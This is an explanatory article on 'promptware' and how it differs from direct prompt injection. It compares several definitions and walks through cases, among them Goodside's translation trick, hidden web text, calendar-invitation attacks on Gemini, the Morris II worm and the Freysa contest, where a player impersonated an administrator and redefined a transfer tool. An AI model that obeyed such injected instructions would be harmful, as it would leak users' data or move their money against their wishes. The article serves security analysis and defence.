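# Promptware: malicious prompts that act as malware, and how they differ from direct prompt injection

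## How applications built on language models confuse instructions with data

Promptware consists of prompts that act as malware by using an application's own data, permissions and tools to cause harm. It targets LLM applications, which send text to a large language model (LLM) and act on the output. An LLM is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers added LLMs to search engines, email clients, code editors and office software. Promptware exploits the way the model processes text, so it does not need a flaw in the application's conventional code.

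### From a question to an action

Suppose an office worker asks the assistant when the budget meeting is and whether it can add the meeting to the calendar. Six things happen before the assistant answers.

1. The application takes a block of instructions that its developer wrote long before. They state that this is an email assistant, that its answers should be short, and that it may search the mailbox, send mail and add calendar entries, with a set format for requesting each. Developers call this block the system prompt.
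2. The application adds the user's question underneath.
3. The model reads both and produces a line of text, in the set format, requesting a mailbox search. The model itself cannot search anything. Ordinary program code recognises the format and runs the search. A function that the application runs when the model asks for it is a tool, and the request is a tool call.
4. The search finds three messages: one from a colleague, one from the finance department, one from a mailing list. The application pastes their text in below the question. This step is retrieval.
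5. The model reads the whole text again, from the developer's first line to the end of the last email, and produces a second tool call, for a calendar entry on Thursday at ten.
6. The application creates the entry and adds a note that it succeeded. The model then writes the sentence that the user sees.

The context window is all the text the model reads at one time. By the fifth step, it contains text from five parties, including three senders whose words neither the developer nor the user chose.

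The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists four design practices behind many attacks on deployed models, and the assistant's design includes all of them. Its developer's instructions are in the same input as everything else. It retrieves outside material while it runs. It uses the model's output to trigger real operations, which some applications do without a human check. It also feeds the results back to the model and repeats the process, which makes it an agent.

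### One sequence of text

In the fifth step, the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers try to set the retrieved emails apart by putting labels or tags around them, or by adding an instruction to treat them only as text to read. Vendors also train models to give the developer's text priority. But the labels and the added instruction are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the right behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

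*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no separate categories for data and instructions. An instruction in a mailing-list email therefore enters the calculation the same way as one from the developer. NIST also traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to instructions and data sharing one channel, which means anyone who can supply data can try to supply instructions.

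Models often treat an email as data rather than as instructions, but nothing enforces the distinction, and the application acts on the model's output either way. The assistant's program code checks whether a tool call has the right format. Unless the developer has added a further check, the code cannot distinguish a call that results from the user's request from one that results from a line in a newsletter.

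### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means getting attacker-written instructions into the context window so that the model follows them. In the first widely seen demonstration, in September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's model for outside developers, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the translation and print a silly boast, and GPT-3 printed the boast. Goodside then added a warning to the opening instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not obey them, but GPT-3 printed the boast again.

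A day after the first example, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He explained that the example mattered because companies were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a customer typed. Within days, people on Twitter got a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to recite its own instructions and threaten the president.

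Willison at first hoped for a technical fix like the one used in databases, where the developer passes instructions and data separately. Readers soon told him that one OpenAI model already accepted them as separate inputs, and that injection through the data input still worked. Separating the inputs does not ensure that the model keeps them separate internally. By April 2023 he considered such a fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

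OpenAI had known of the weakness since the spring of 2022. Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it found the problem while using GPT-3 for classification tasks and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May. It published the report on 22 September, after Goodside's examples had made the problem public. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) likewise credits Preamble's Jon Cefalu with reporting the problem and Goodside with publishing it.

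Goodside's translation trick is an example of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and enters the text in the application's own input. Writers differ on how broadly they use "direct". NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's instructions follow more trusted ones, such as the system prompt, and the broader term "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the main user. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker starts with whatever access the application gives its users.

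In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the application will read for someone else, such as an email or a web page, and never needs to open the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion software and test applications of their own. David C gives a mild example in which a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter is both the user and the victim.

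A jailbreak is text that makes a model do what its training or its developer's instructions forbid. For example, a customer might use role-play to get a shop's chatbot to swear when its instructions forbid swearing. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on prompt security, defines the term broadly to include attacks on the filters around a model as well as on the model's instructions.

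People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and one piece of text can be both. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) separates them by what each achieves. An injection gets the attacker's instructions into the context window, and a jailbreak gets past a refusal once they are there. The paper also notes that an attacker may not need a jailbreak, because the model has no reason to refuse an injected instruction to do something it would normally do. An email assistant, for example, is built to forward messages, so an attacker may be able to make it forward one without a jailbreak.

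### What each part of an application adds to an attacker's reach

Goodside's trick produced a rude line of text on the attacker's own screen. The same trick does more damage in an application with more components around the model, and how much more depends on those components.

Retrieval lets more people write into the context window. According to Greshake and colleagues, an attacker can put instructions on a web page and push the page up the search rankings, leave them in a public code repository, send them by email, or slip them into text that a visitor copies from a site and pastes into a chatbot. If the model accepts images, the instructions can also be inside an image. When the researchers tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions that were invisible to a human reader of the page still affected the model. Retrieval also means an attacker doesn't have to target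 each user separately, since, as Brodt and colleagues observe, one poisoned page can reach every user whose application fetches it.

Tools determine what a successful injection can do. An attacker can corrupt a summary or have the model recommend a fraudulent website even if the model has no tools, and this can harm a user who trusts the output. When the model does have tools, its output becomes an operation on real accounts. David C advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. The security term for this is a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that makes a request on behalf of somebody with low ones. A stranger has no right to read the office worker's mailbox, but the assistant does, and it also reads what strangers send. An assistant that can search old mail and send new mail can therefore be used to carry private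 data out of the company, a scenario that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023.

Larger applications split the work among several agents, such as one for email and another for the calendar or smart-home devices. A model called the orchestrator plans the task and decides which agent or tool acts next. This division can protect the application, because the agent that reads untrusted mail may have no dangerous tools of its own. But that agent returns its results as text, which enters the orchestrator's context window. An instruction from an email that remains in this text can influence agents that never received the email. Brodt and colleagues cite attacks that place a conditional instruction in the orchestrator's context window, where it takes effect only at a later turn of the conversation.

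Long-term memory is a store of notes that an application keeps between conversations and adds to later context windows, so that the user does not have to repeat details such as a dietary requirement or a preferred writing style. An injected instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends, but if the model copies it into memory, it returns in the next conversation, even after the email or web page that carried it is gone. Greshake and colleagues also raised this possibility, along with a variant in which one application writes the instruction into a memory that other applications share.

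The same paper also argued that prompts themselves could now act as malware. For example, an email assistant that reads and sends messages could pass a malicious prompt from one mailbox to the next, as a computer worm would.

### Malware, payload and kill chain in ordinary computing

NIST's online glossary collects definitions of malware from many official documents. Most describe it as software or firmware intended to run an unauthorised process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means exposing data, altering data, or stopping people from using what is theirs. Intent distinguishes malware from a program with a harmful bug. Several definitions add that malware usually enters a system covertly. Types of malware differ in how they spread and what they do. A virus attaches itself to other programs, a worm spreads by itself from machine to machine, a Trojan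 horse is disguised as something useful, and spyware monitors the user.

Security engineers also distinguish a piece of malware's payload from the rest of its code. The payload does the harm, such as encrypting the victim's files, and the rest gets the payload onto the machine, hides it or spreads it. One delivery method can carry many payloads, so blocking one payload leaves the delivery method usable. In a malicious prompt, the payload is the part that states the harmful action, and another part gets the model to obey it.

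A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages, each of which a defender can try to block. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the model to computer security in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They argued that the usual tools were inadequate against well-resourced groups that pursue the same targets for years, because virus scanners and intrusion detectors concentrated on vulnerabilities and incident response started from the assumption that the intruder had already succeeded.

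Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?* lists seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In a typical attack on an office, the attacker studies the company and its staff, builds a document that contains malicious code, and emails it to an accountant. When the accountant opens the document, the code runs through a flaw in the word processor and installs a program that survives a restart. That program contacts a server the attacker controls and waits for orders over this "command and control" (C2) channel. The attacker then copies the payroll files, which were the goal of the attack.

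Soon afterwards, MITRE (2012), a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, argued that defenders who understand an adversary's kill chain have more opportunities to discover an attack and respond to it. The company in the example could have filtered the email, patched the word processor, blocked the new program or noticed it contacting an unknown server. Any one of these might have protected the payroll files, even if every earlier defence had failed.

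## What promptware means and what it excludes

Greshake and colleagues suggested in early 2023 that a prompt could act as malware. Eighteen months later, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) introduced the name "promptware" in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*. Nassi has since co-written three more definitions, each with a different boundary for what counts as promptware.

### Four definitions in eighteen months

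Cohen and colleagues defined promptware as a user input with two parts: a jailbreak, which gets the model to obey, and one or more commands, which make the model return the output that triggers a harmful operation. They reasoned that jailbreaking a chatbot is of little use to an attacker, because it yields only insults or dangerous information that is easy to find on the web. When an application acts on the model's output, however, a jailbreak can change what the application does. They used "user input" broadly to include, for example, an email that an assistant reads on its owner's behalf, so the definition covered indirect as well as direct injection.

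Cohen and colleagues called promptware "0-click polymorphic malware". Polymorphic malware normally rewrites its own code from copy to copy so that scanners fail to recognise it. The researchers used "polymorphic" more loosely, to mean that the attacker can change the text to suit the target and the aim by combining any jailbreak with any command. In one variant, which they named the Advanced PromptWare Threat, the attacker leaves even the choice of harmful action to the model and does not know the outcome in advance.

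In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, redefined promptware as text, image or audio prompts "engineered to behave like malware" that manipulate a model while it is running. Such prompts could harm an application's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or its users' privacy.

The new definition of promptware drops the jailbreak included in the 2024 definition. One of the study's fourteen attacks deletes events from the victim's calendar. Because deleting events is part of a calendar assistant's job, this attack may need no jailbreak, so the 2024 definition could exclude it. The new definition also covers attacks that change only what the user reads, since the fourteen include spam and toxic replies as well as covertly streaming video and opening a window in the victim's home.

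The definition also no longer included "zero-click". Nassi and colleagues reserved that term for attacks that need no action from the victim, and gave a lower likelihood score to attacks that, like their own, wait for the user to ask about emails or meetings.

Official definitions of malware mention confidentiality, integrity and availability, but so do definitions of nearly every other kind of security breach. A thief who guesses a password, for example, breaches confidentiality without using malware. The 2025 definition therefore relies mostly on the phrase "behave like malware" to set promptware apart. Nassi and colleagues explain this phrase mainly through examples: prompts that spread like worms, steal information, disable a service, or receive commands from a remote server.

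The kill-chain paper has two versions, which differ on this point. In the first, dated 14 January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed that "attacks targeting LLM-based applications constitute a distinct class of malware". Taken literally, this is the widest of the four definitions. It sets no conditions on what the attack does or how it gets in, so it would cover a customer's messages that persuade a shop's chatbot to swear.

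In the second version, released on 10 February, the title describes prompt injection as a "Multistep Malware Delivery Mechanism" instead of "a Multi-Step Malware". In the new abstract, Brodt and colleagues describe promptware as a class of "malware execution mechanism". In ordinary computing, malware is distinct from the mechanisms that deliver and execute it. With ransomware, for example, the malware is the program that encrypts the files, an email attachment may deliver it, and an interpreter or processor executes it.

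The February wording fits attacks in which a prompt delivers separate malware. In a 2024 demonstration called ZombAIs, an injected prompt got Anthropic's Claude, running as an agent that operates a computer, to execute code that installed a conventional remote-control program. The wording fits badly when a prompt makes an email assistant find and forward private messages, because the prompt is the only malware and there is no second program to deliver or execute.

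The February paper does not keep to its new wording either. Its formal definition still describes promptware as "prompt-initiated malware", a family of prompts "engineered to behave like malware". Brodt and colleagues add to the 2025 wording that such prompts work by abusing the application's context, permissions and functionality. This addition is the most useful part of the definition because readers can test a case by asking whether the prompt used something that belonged to the application. In an essay for Lawfare three days later, they write of the types of malware that promptware executes, such as spyware. "Malware" there seems to mean the harmful behaviour rather than any program.

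### The comparison with older injection attacks

The argument for the malware label rests on a comparison with three older attacks. The first is SQL injection, which exploits the language many programs use to send commands to a database. If an online shop builds such a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the search box, a visitor who types SQL code instead of a product name may be able to make the database return other customers' records. In script injection, the attacker's text ends up where an interpreter for a language such as JavaScript or Python will run it, for example in a web page that other people open. In operating-system command injection, the text ends up in a command that the application passes to the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

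Brodt and colleagues compare the four attacks on ten dimensions. These five carry most of the argument:

| | SQL injection | Script injection | Operating-system command injection | Prompt injection or promptware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause: no separation between | SQL code and data | code and data | shell commands and their arguments | instructions and user input |
| What executes the attacker's text | database engine | language interpreter or virtual machine | operating-system shell | the LLM |
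| Same input, same result? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| What the attacker compromises | the database | the application | the operating system | the application |
| Outcomes | corruption and theft of data | worms, remote code execution | remote code execution | theft of data or cryptocurrency, spyware, worms, trojans, and remote code execution in some agents |

Remote code execution means an attacker runs their own programs on someone else's machine. An attacker can do this with a prompt only in an application that can run shell commands, such as a coding agent.

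All four attacks have the same root cause, so the first row supports the old analogy with SQL injection. Brodt and colleagues base their case against the analogy on the last two rows. An SQL injection usually stays inside the database, but an injected prompt can use every permission and tool the application has. They conclude that the analogy understates how much harm a prompt can do and how many kinds.

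They find script injection the closest match for the same reason. Like promptware, an injected script runs inside an application, can affect many people, and can sometimes lead to remote code execution. One of their examples is the Samy worm of 2005, a script that copied itself from one MySpace profile to another as people viewed the pages. It acted with the rights of whoever was logged in, much as an injected prompt acts with the rights of the person whose mailbox the assistant can open. Script injection resembles promptware in its consequences, but it works more like SQL injection, because an interpreter runs a valid script the same way every time, while a language model may follow a prompt once and not the next time.

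The comparison indirectly supports the malware label. Samy was a few lines of injected text, and security engineers readily called it a worm. Being injected text therefore does not disqualify a prompt from being malware.

The contrast with SQL injection is less sharp than it appears in the table. David C, writing for the NCSC, notes that SQL injection can let an attacker run code as the database server, which Brodt and colleagues do not list among its outcomes. The table also compares a typical SQL injection with a prompt injection in a very capable application. A prompt injection against a chatbot with no tools and no private data does less damage than an SQL injection that empties a customer database.

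### What the NCSC argued

Brodt and colleagues cite the NCSC in support of their view. Directly after arguing that prompt injection has the wider reach and the worse outcomes, they write that the agency has "accordingly" emphasised that prompt injection is not SQL injection, and has described prompt injection as "dangerously misunderstood". They cite two press articles for this. One of them, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, opens with a different point, that defenders may never fully mitigate the flaw.

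The NCSC's post is also about that matter. In it, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, and the title adds that prompt injection "may be worse", but the phrase "dangerously misunderstood" does not appear. David C's reason is that SQL injection has a complete fix. Parameterised queries, which Willison had hoped to copy, keep a visitor's text separate from the database command, so the database never interprets that text as a command. Related flaws have fixes that work on the same principle, such as processors that tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, so David C expects that developers will be able to reduce the risk of prompt injection but not remove it. A developer who thinks of it as another SQL injection will look for a complete fix and may believe a vendor who offers one.

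David C comes closest to a claim about severity when recounting the history of SQL injection. It became public in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C warns of "a similar wave of breaches" if developers now build language models into most applications without planning for injection. The NCSC's press notice, which the trade body ADS reposted as *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), went further and warned that the breaches could exceed those of the 2010s. Both warnings are forecasts about large numbers of badly designed applications. Neither is a claim that a single prompt injection does more harm than a single SQL injection, which Brodt and colleagues' argument requires.

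David C also rejects the idea behind the table. In the post, he recommends that developers stop treating prompt injection as code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a confused deputy that no fix can make safe. Brodt and colleagues place prompt injection among the code injections and ask which of them it most resembles. Both approaches assume that some injections will succeed, so they lead to similar advice. But on David C's account the attacker has misled a deputy, which makes it less obvious that the misleading words are malware.

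### Whether the malware label fits

*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review by the security software vendor Kodem, appeared two days after the first version of the kill-chain paper. Kodem agrees that prompt injection is only the point of entry and finds the stages useful. It calls the malware label "evocative—but imprecise" because a prompt contains no executable binary, its persistence is often probabilistic, its spread depends on how people and applications pass text around, and the harm depends on the application's permissions rather than on code that the attacker runs.

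The lack of a binary is the weakest of these objections. Samy and the macros that attackers hide in office documents have no binary either. Both are text that a host program interprets. Limited permissions do not distinguish promptware from ordinary malware either, because a virus that runs under a restricted account is also limited. A prompt can also replicate. The Morris II worm, which Nassi and two colleagues built for research, instructs an email assistant to copy the prompt into outgoing messages. Kodem is right that the copy does not spread until somebody uses the assistant to write an email, but many older email viruses also needed a person to open them.

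Variation between runs is a more serious difference, and Brodt and colleagues concede it in their own table. Ordinary malware also fails, but usually for a reason an analyst can find, such as a missing file or a patched flaw. A prompt may work one day and fail the next in the same application with nothing changed. It may also stop working permanently when the vendor retrains the model, and Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that any particular jailbreak loses its effect over time. An analyst can run a captured malicious program to establish what it does, but can establish only how often a captured prompt worked, on which model, and with what else in the context window.

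A prompt also works only if the model follows it. Unlike an interpreter, which runs any valid script, a model can refuse, and the attacker may have to get round the refusal with role-play or a false pretext. In the Lawfare essay, Brodt and colleagues themselves compare some of these techniques to social engineering, the security term for tricking people. That comparison counts against the label, because nobody calls a fraudulent email malware, even though one that persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice can cost a company more than a virus would. The case for the label rests on what can happen after the model complies. Some malicious prompts have done the equivalent of copying themselves to the accountant's contacts or fetching new instructions every morning, which a fraudulent invoice does not do. The label fits those prompts much better than it fits a prompt that works once and disappears.

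Brodt and colleagues use the name more broadly. Their table has a single column for "Promptware / Prompt Injection", as if the two were the same, but their kill chain makes prompt injection only the first of seven stages. In some of the thirty-six cases they survey, the attacker only changes an answer. In one, text inside an image redirects the reply of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures. In another, hidden text on a web page alters what ChatGPT's search tool reports about the page. In a third, ArtPrompt, researchers draw a forbidden word in typed characters so that a model will respond to a request it would otherwise refuse. ArtPrompt uses none of an application's tools or permissions, so it does not meet the paper's own definition. It would not have met the 2024 definition either, since Cohen and colleagues introduced the word to separate attacks on applications from jailbreaks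 of this kind.

In their Lawfare essay, Brodt and colleagues write that the goal of promptware "is not just to make a chatbot say something offensive" and is "often" a tangible harm such as fraud or data theft. Because of the qualifiers "not just" and "often", this description does not exclude prompts that only make a chatbot say something offensive.

Kodem also asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident in the same way. Brodt and colleagues address this only for the stages. They accept that attackers skip or merge stages and that the boundaries can blur, and they describe the kill chain as a tool for structured thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". This is a fair defence of a kill chain, which can be useful even when an attack does not fit it neatly, but a weaker defence of a definition, because a definition should tell people which attacks it covers.

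Proponents of the term "promptware" argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all. People use it both for making a chatbot reply rudely and for an attack that survives for weeks, moves between applications and operates devices in somebody's home. If the more elaborate attacks are called malware, security staff can see that their experience with malware applies, and managers can see that filtering prompts will not be enough. This is a good reason to have a separate word for those attacks, but "promptware" will become another catch-all if it also covers rude replies.

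In the essay, Brodt and colleagues compare promptware with Stuxnet and NotPetya as operations in several stages. But Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, and NotPetya shut down companies around the world in 2017. Nothing in the researchers' survey approaches either one in scale.

Not everyone who discusses these attacks calls them promptware. Google's statement on the Gemini research, in the shortened version that Nassi and colleagues print, refers to "theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques", although the researchers had demonstrated the attacks on Google's live products. David C uses only the term "prompt injection". Kodem prefers "agentic application exploits", which implies that the fault is in the application around the model.

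### What the term leaves out

Brodt and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that exploit ordinary software flaws in an LLM application. One such flaw is a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. An attacker who takes over an email assistant this way may steal the same messages that a malicious prompt would, but the attack is not promptware because no prompt starts it and the model plays no part in it. The distinction is based on how the attack gets in, since both kinds of attack exploit much the same confusion of data with instructions. Nassi and colleagues had drawn the same contrast in 2025, when they said they believed, without having measured it, that LLM applications were by then more susceptible to promptware than to memory flaws.

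Promptware also excludes attacks on a model's training, because the definitions of August 2025 and February 2026 both specify manipulation of a model that is already running. In the Lawfare essay, Brodt and colleagues mention malicious instructions in material "incorporated into the AI's learning", which could wrongly suggest that training attacks count. The two attacks they describe in detail use a calendar invitation and an email, which reach the model through its context window and do not alter its training.

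One of the paper's own examples is a borderline case of promptware. In early 2025, AiXBT, an AI agent that traded cryptocurrency, sent an attacker about 55 ether, then worth roughly $105,000. Brodt and colleagues use the case to show that prompts can be used to steal cryptocurrency. By their account, the attacker first gained access to the agent's dashboard and queued the commands there. If the attacker broke in by ordinary means, they did not need to confuse the model about whose instructions it was reading, because the commands came through the operators' own channel. In that case, the theft looks more like unauthorized use of the dashboard than like promptware.

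Ordinary malware that calls a language model is not promptware. For example, a program might infect a laptop in the usual way and then ask an online model to write commands for finding and copying the owner's documents. The program's prompts serve a crime, but the malware is the program itself, and the model is a service the attacker uses. In promptware, the attacker turns the victim's own application against the victim. Cohen and colleagues made this distinction in 2024, when they listed research on the offensive use of generative AI as unrelated to their own.

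Most cases can be classified by asking whose application the model serves and whether a prompt subverted it. Some attacks would still combine promptware with ordinary malware. If a conventional virus wrote a malicious instruction into a file that the victim's coding agent reads at the start of each session, the virus would be ordinary malware and the instruction would be promptware.

Some software engineers use "promptware" in a sense unrelated to malware, to mean software whose behaviour developers specify in prompts instead of program code. In this sense, the instructions that tell an office assistant to keep its answers short are promptware, and so is the assistant built on them. Work on testing or maintaining promptware usually concerns this kind of software.

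## How promptware differs from direct prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and enters the malicious prompt through the application's own input. The term "promptware" describes what a prompt does once the model reads it, regardless of who wrote it or how it arrived, so an attack can be both direct prompt injection and promptware.

The researchers who introduced the word "promptware" use it for both direct and indirect injection. Nassi and colleagues write that an attacker can use direct injection, for example to extract an application's data or force a chatbot to give discounts, or indirect injection, to steal from the person using the application. Cohen and colleagues had already tried both routes in 2024, on a personal assistant and a shop's chatbot that they built for the purpose.

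Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of attack, each with a documented case:

| | Changes only an answer | Makes the application act |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct:** the attacker is the user | Riley Goodside's translation trick makes GPT-3 print a boast (2022) | A player's message makes an AI agent called Freysa pay out about $47,000 (2024) |
| **Indirect:** the attacker is someone else | Hidden text on a web page makes a ChatGPT search summary favourable (2024) | A calendar invitation makes a Gemini assistant open a window in the victim's home (2025) |

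The two cases on the right are the clearest examples of promptware because the model's output triggers an operation. Freysa is also a direct prompt injection. Goodside's trick is just a direct prompt injection, since its only result was a silly sentence on his own screen.

The search case is harder to classify. In December 2024, The Guardian reported tests of ChatGPT's search tool in which invisible text on a web page could produce a favourable assessment despite negative reviews. The tool only fetched and summarised the page, but a reader who trusted the summary might have bought something they would otherwise have avoided. Brodt and colleagues include the case in their survey of promptware, but they record only hidden text and a manipulated answer, with no jailbreak, persistence or spread. The case fits the 2025 definition, which also covers spam and toxic replies, but the malware label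 adds little because "indirect prompt injection" already describes it completely.

### Which differences are fixed and which are only common

People who contrast direct prompt injection with promptware usually picture the first as a person typing into a chatbot and the second as a prepared text in someone else's mailbox. Most of the differences between these two cases are typical but not necessary.

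| | Typical direct injection | Typical promptware | Does the difference hold by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker read the replies and retry? | Yes | No | Only for direct injection, where the attacker is always the user |
| Is the text prepared and reusable? | Often improvised | Prepared, and usable on many victims | No |
| Who suffers the harm? | The application's owner | The application's user | No |
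| Whose permissions does the attack use? | Sometimes none, otherwise the application's | The application's, often on the victim's account | Only for promptware, which must exploit what the application has |
| How long does it last? | Until the conversation ends | Sometimes for weeks | No |
| How far does it spread? | It stays in one conversation | Sometimes to other agents, applications or people | No |
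| What traces remain? | The text, in the attacker's own conversation | An outside email or page, and an ordinary request from the victim | No |
| Which defence suits it? | Limiting tools to the user's own rights | Distrusting outside content and asking the user before acting | No |

A direct attacker can read a refusal and reword the request. Hong and colleagues describe several types of jailbreak that exploit this, including conversations that become more harmful one turn at a time and automated attacks in which a second language model keeps improving the prompt. An attacker who sends a malicious email usually cannot see how the victim's assistant responds, but anyone can open an account with a public assistant and test the prompt there. Nassi and colleagues ran all their experiments on their own Gemini accounts. Such tests cannot reproduce everything in the victim's context window, such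 as the other emails the assistant will read alongside the malicious one.

Reuse is also common in direct attacks. Hong and colleagues collected 445,752 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a system prompt, from 48 sources. Some promptware, however, is difficult to reuse. The simpler of the two kinds that Cohen and colleagues built requires the attacker to know how the target application queries its model, so the attacker has to write it for that application.

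Permissions matter most in practice because they determine which defences work. A shopper who attacks a shop's chatbot gains something only if the chatbot can do more than the shopper can, such as write to the table of prices. The shop could prevent this by running every tool call with the shopper's own rights. The same measure would not protect an email assistant from a malicious message, because the attacker wants the rights of the mailbox's owner, and the assistant needs those rights to do its job.

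After the Gemini research, Google told Nassi and colleagues that it had strengthened the step in which the assistant asks the user to confirm a sensitive action. This can stop an indirect attack, because the victim sees the question and may notice that they never asked for a window to open. It doesn't stop a direct attack, where the user being asked is the attacker and will agree.

The attacks leave different traces for a similar reason. A direct attack leaves the malicious text in a conversation under the attacker's own account. After the Freysa contest, Willison studied the site's source code to extract what he thought was the winning conversation, which he published in *0xfreysa/agent*. After an indirect attack, the victim's conversation may contain only a harmless question, such as one about tomorrow's meetings, and an investigator must then work out which retrieved item carried the instruction.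 If that item was a web page, the attacker may have changed it since.

Even promptware need not last long or spread widely, since Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers skip stages. Their survey gives some support to the view that direct attacks are short-lived. It lists a direct prompt or message as the way in for only three of its thirty-six cases: Freysa, the experiment on the shop's chatbot, and an attack on DeepSeek's web application that led to an account takeover. ArtPrompt, which the survey lists by its encoding method, would be a fourth. None of the four shows persistence. However, the sample is small, the researchers chose the cases themselves, and the definition of a direct attack does not rule out persistence. A user could plant an instruction in a memory or database that other people's sessions share.

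### Four questions for classifying an attack

Most cases can be classified by asking who wrote the text, how it entered the context window, what it makes the application do, and whether it acts again after the model's first response.

An attack counts as promptware because of what the application does, whereas the distinction between direct and indirect injection depends on who wrote the prompt and how it entered the application. The application doesn't have to act after its first response for the attack to be promptware, but such action strengthens the comparison with malware.

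| Case | Who wrote it? | How did it enter? | What does the application do? | Does it act again? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user overrides a chatbot's instructions | The user | The user typed it | Gives an answer that the developer forbade | No | Direct injection |
| A shopper's prompt alters a shop's database | The user | The user typed it | Changes the shop's records | No, but the change remains | Direct injection and promptware |
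| Hidden web text skews a search summary | The page's author | The application fetched the page | Gives a slanted answer | Only if another search fetches the page | Indirect injection, and promptware on the wider definitions |
| A poisoned calendar invitation | A stranger | The application read the calendar | Deletes events or operates devices | Sometimes, at a later turn | Indirect injection and promptware |
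| A link pre-fills the user's input | A stranger | Through the user's own input | Sends private data out | Yes, during the session | Promptware, and neither direct nor indirect in the usual sense |

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a customer's messages led a shop's chatbot to modify database tables, which could have produced unauthorised discounts. A false price would stay in the database after the conversation ended, but this is not what security engineers mean by persistence in malware, because the malicious instruction itself would be gone. The shop could repair the damage by correcting the price. If the instruction had survived in the chatbot's memory, the shop would also have to find and remove it.

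Unlike an attacker who types a prompt directly into the assistant, a stranger can put the prompt in the title of a calendar invitation, and the attack begins when the victim asks the assistant about upcoming events. In some versions, something the victim says later in the conversation triggers the harmful action, so it does not happen as soon as the assistant reads the calendar.

Pre-filled links do not fit the division between direct and indirect prompt injection. In the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, which Brodt and colleagues date to January 2026, the attacker's prompt is part of a web address. When the victim clicks the link, the assistant receives the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Some "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites use the same mechanism.

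In a direct injection, the text normally comes through the input and the user is its author. The link's text also comes through the input, but someone else wrote it. The link doesn't match the usual account of indirect injection either, in which the application retrieves the attacker's text from an outside source such as a web page. Brodt and colleagues define direct and indirect injection in much the same way, and their survey lists the web address as the entry point without assigning it to either.

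The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, classifies injections by channel. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines a direct injection as a user's input altering the model's behaviour in unintended ways, even if the user provides that input inadvertently. The link is therefore a direct injection under this definition, whether or not the user is the attacker. A definition based on who attacks whom classifies the same link as an indirect injection, because the user is the victim.

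The choice of label affects defence. An application that marks retrieved content as untrusted will not mark the link's text, because it records that text as the user's own request. Limiting tools to the user's rights does not help either, because the attacker wants those same rights. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a similar problem arises when someone pastes text from a website into a chatbot. In such cases, "a stranger's text in the user's input" is more informative than either label.

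### The Freysa contest

Brodt and colleagues call the Freysa case a "heist" and describe it as the first real-world financial impact of promptware. The money was the prize in a public game, so the case is not strong evidence that direct injection can do serious harm.

On 22 November 2024, developers released Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency prize pool and had a tool for transferring it to a player. They instructed it never to send the money, whatever anyone said. Anyone could pay to send it a message. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500. The game added 70% of each fee to the prize. By the time somebody won, 195 players had sent 482 messages and the pool held $47,316.05.

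Many players tried to argue the agent out of its rule. Some posed as security auditors, and one claimed that paying out would build trust between humans and machines. The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, instead sent a message that, according to the technology news site The Decoder, imitated an administrator, discouraged the agent from giving warnings, and redefined the transfer tool as one for incoming payments. The player then offered to donate $100. The model called the tool to accept the donation, and the tool sent the player the whole balance of 13.19 ether.

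The prohibition was still in the context window when this happened, and the player had not persuaded the model to drop it. Because of the false description of the tool, the model no longer treated the call as a payment out, so the prohibition did not seem to apply. The tool's code still worked as it always had.

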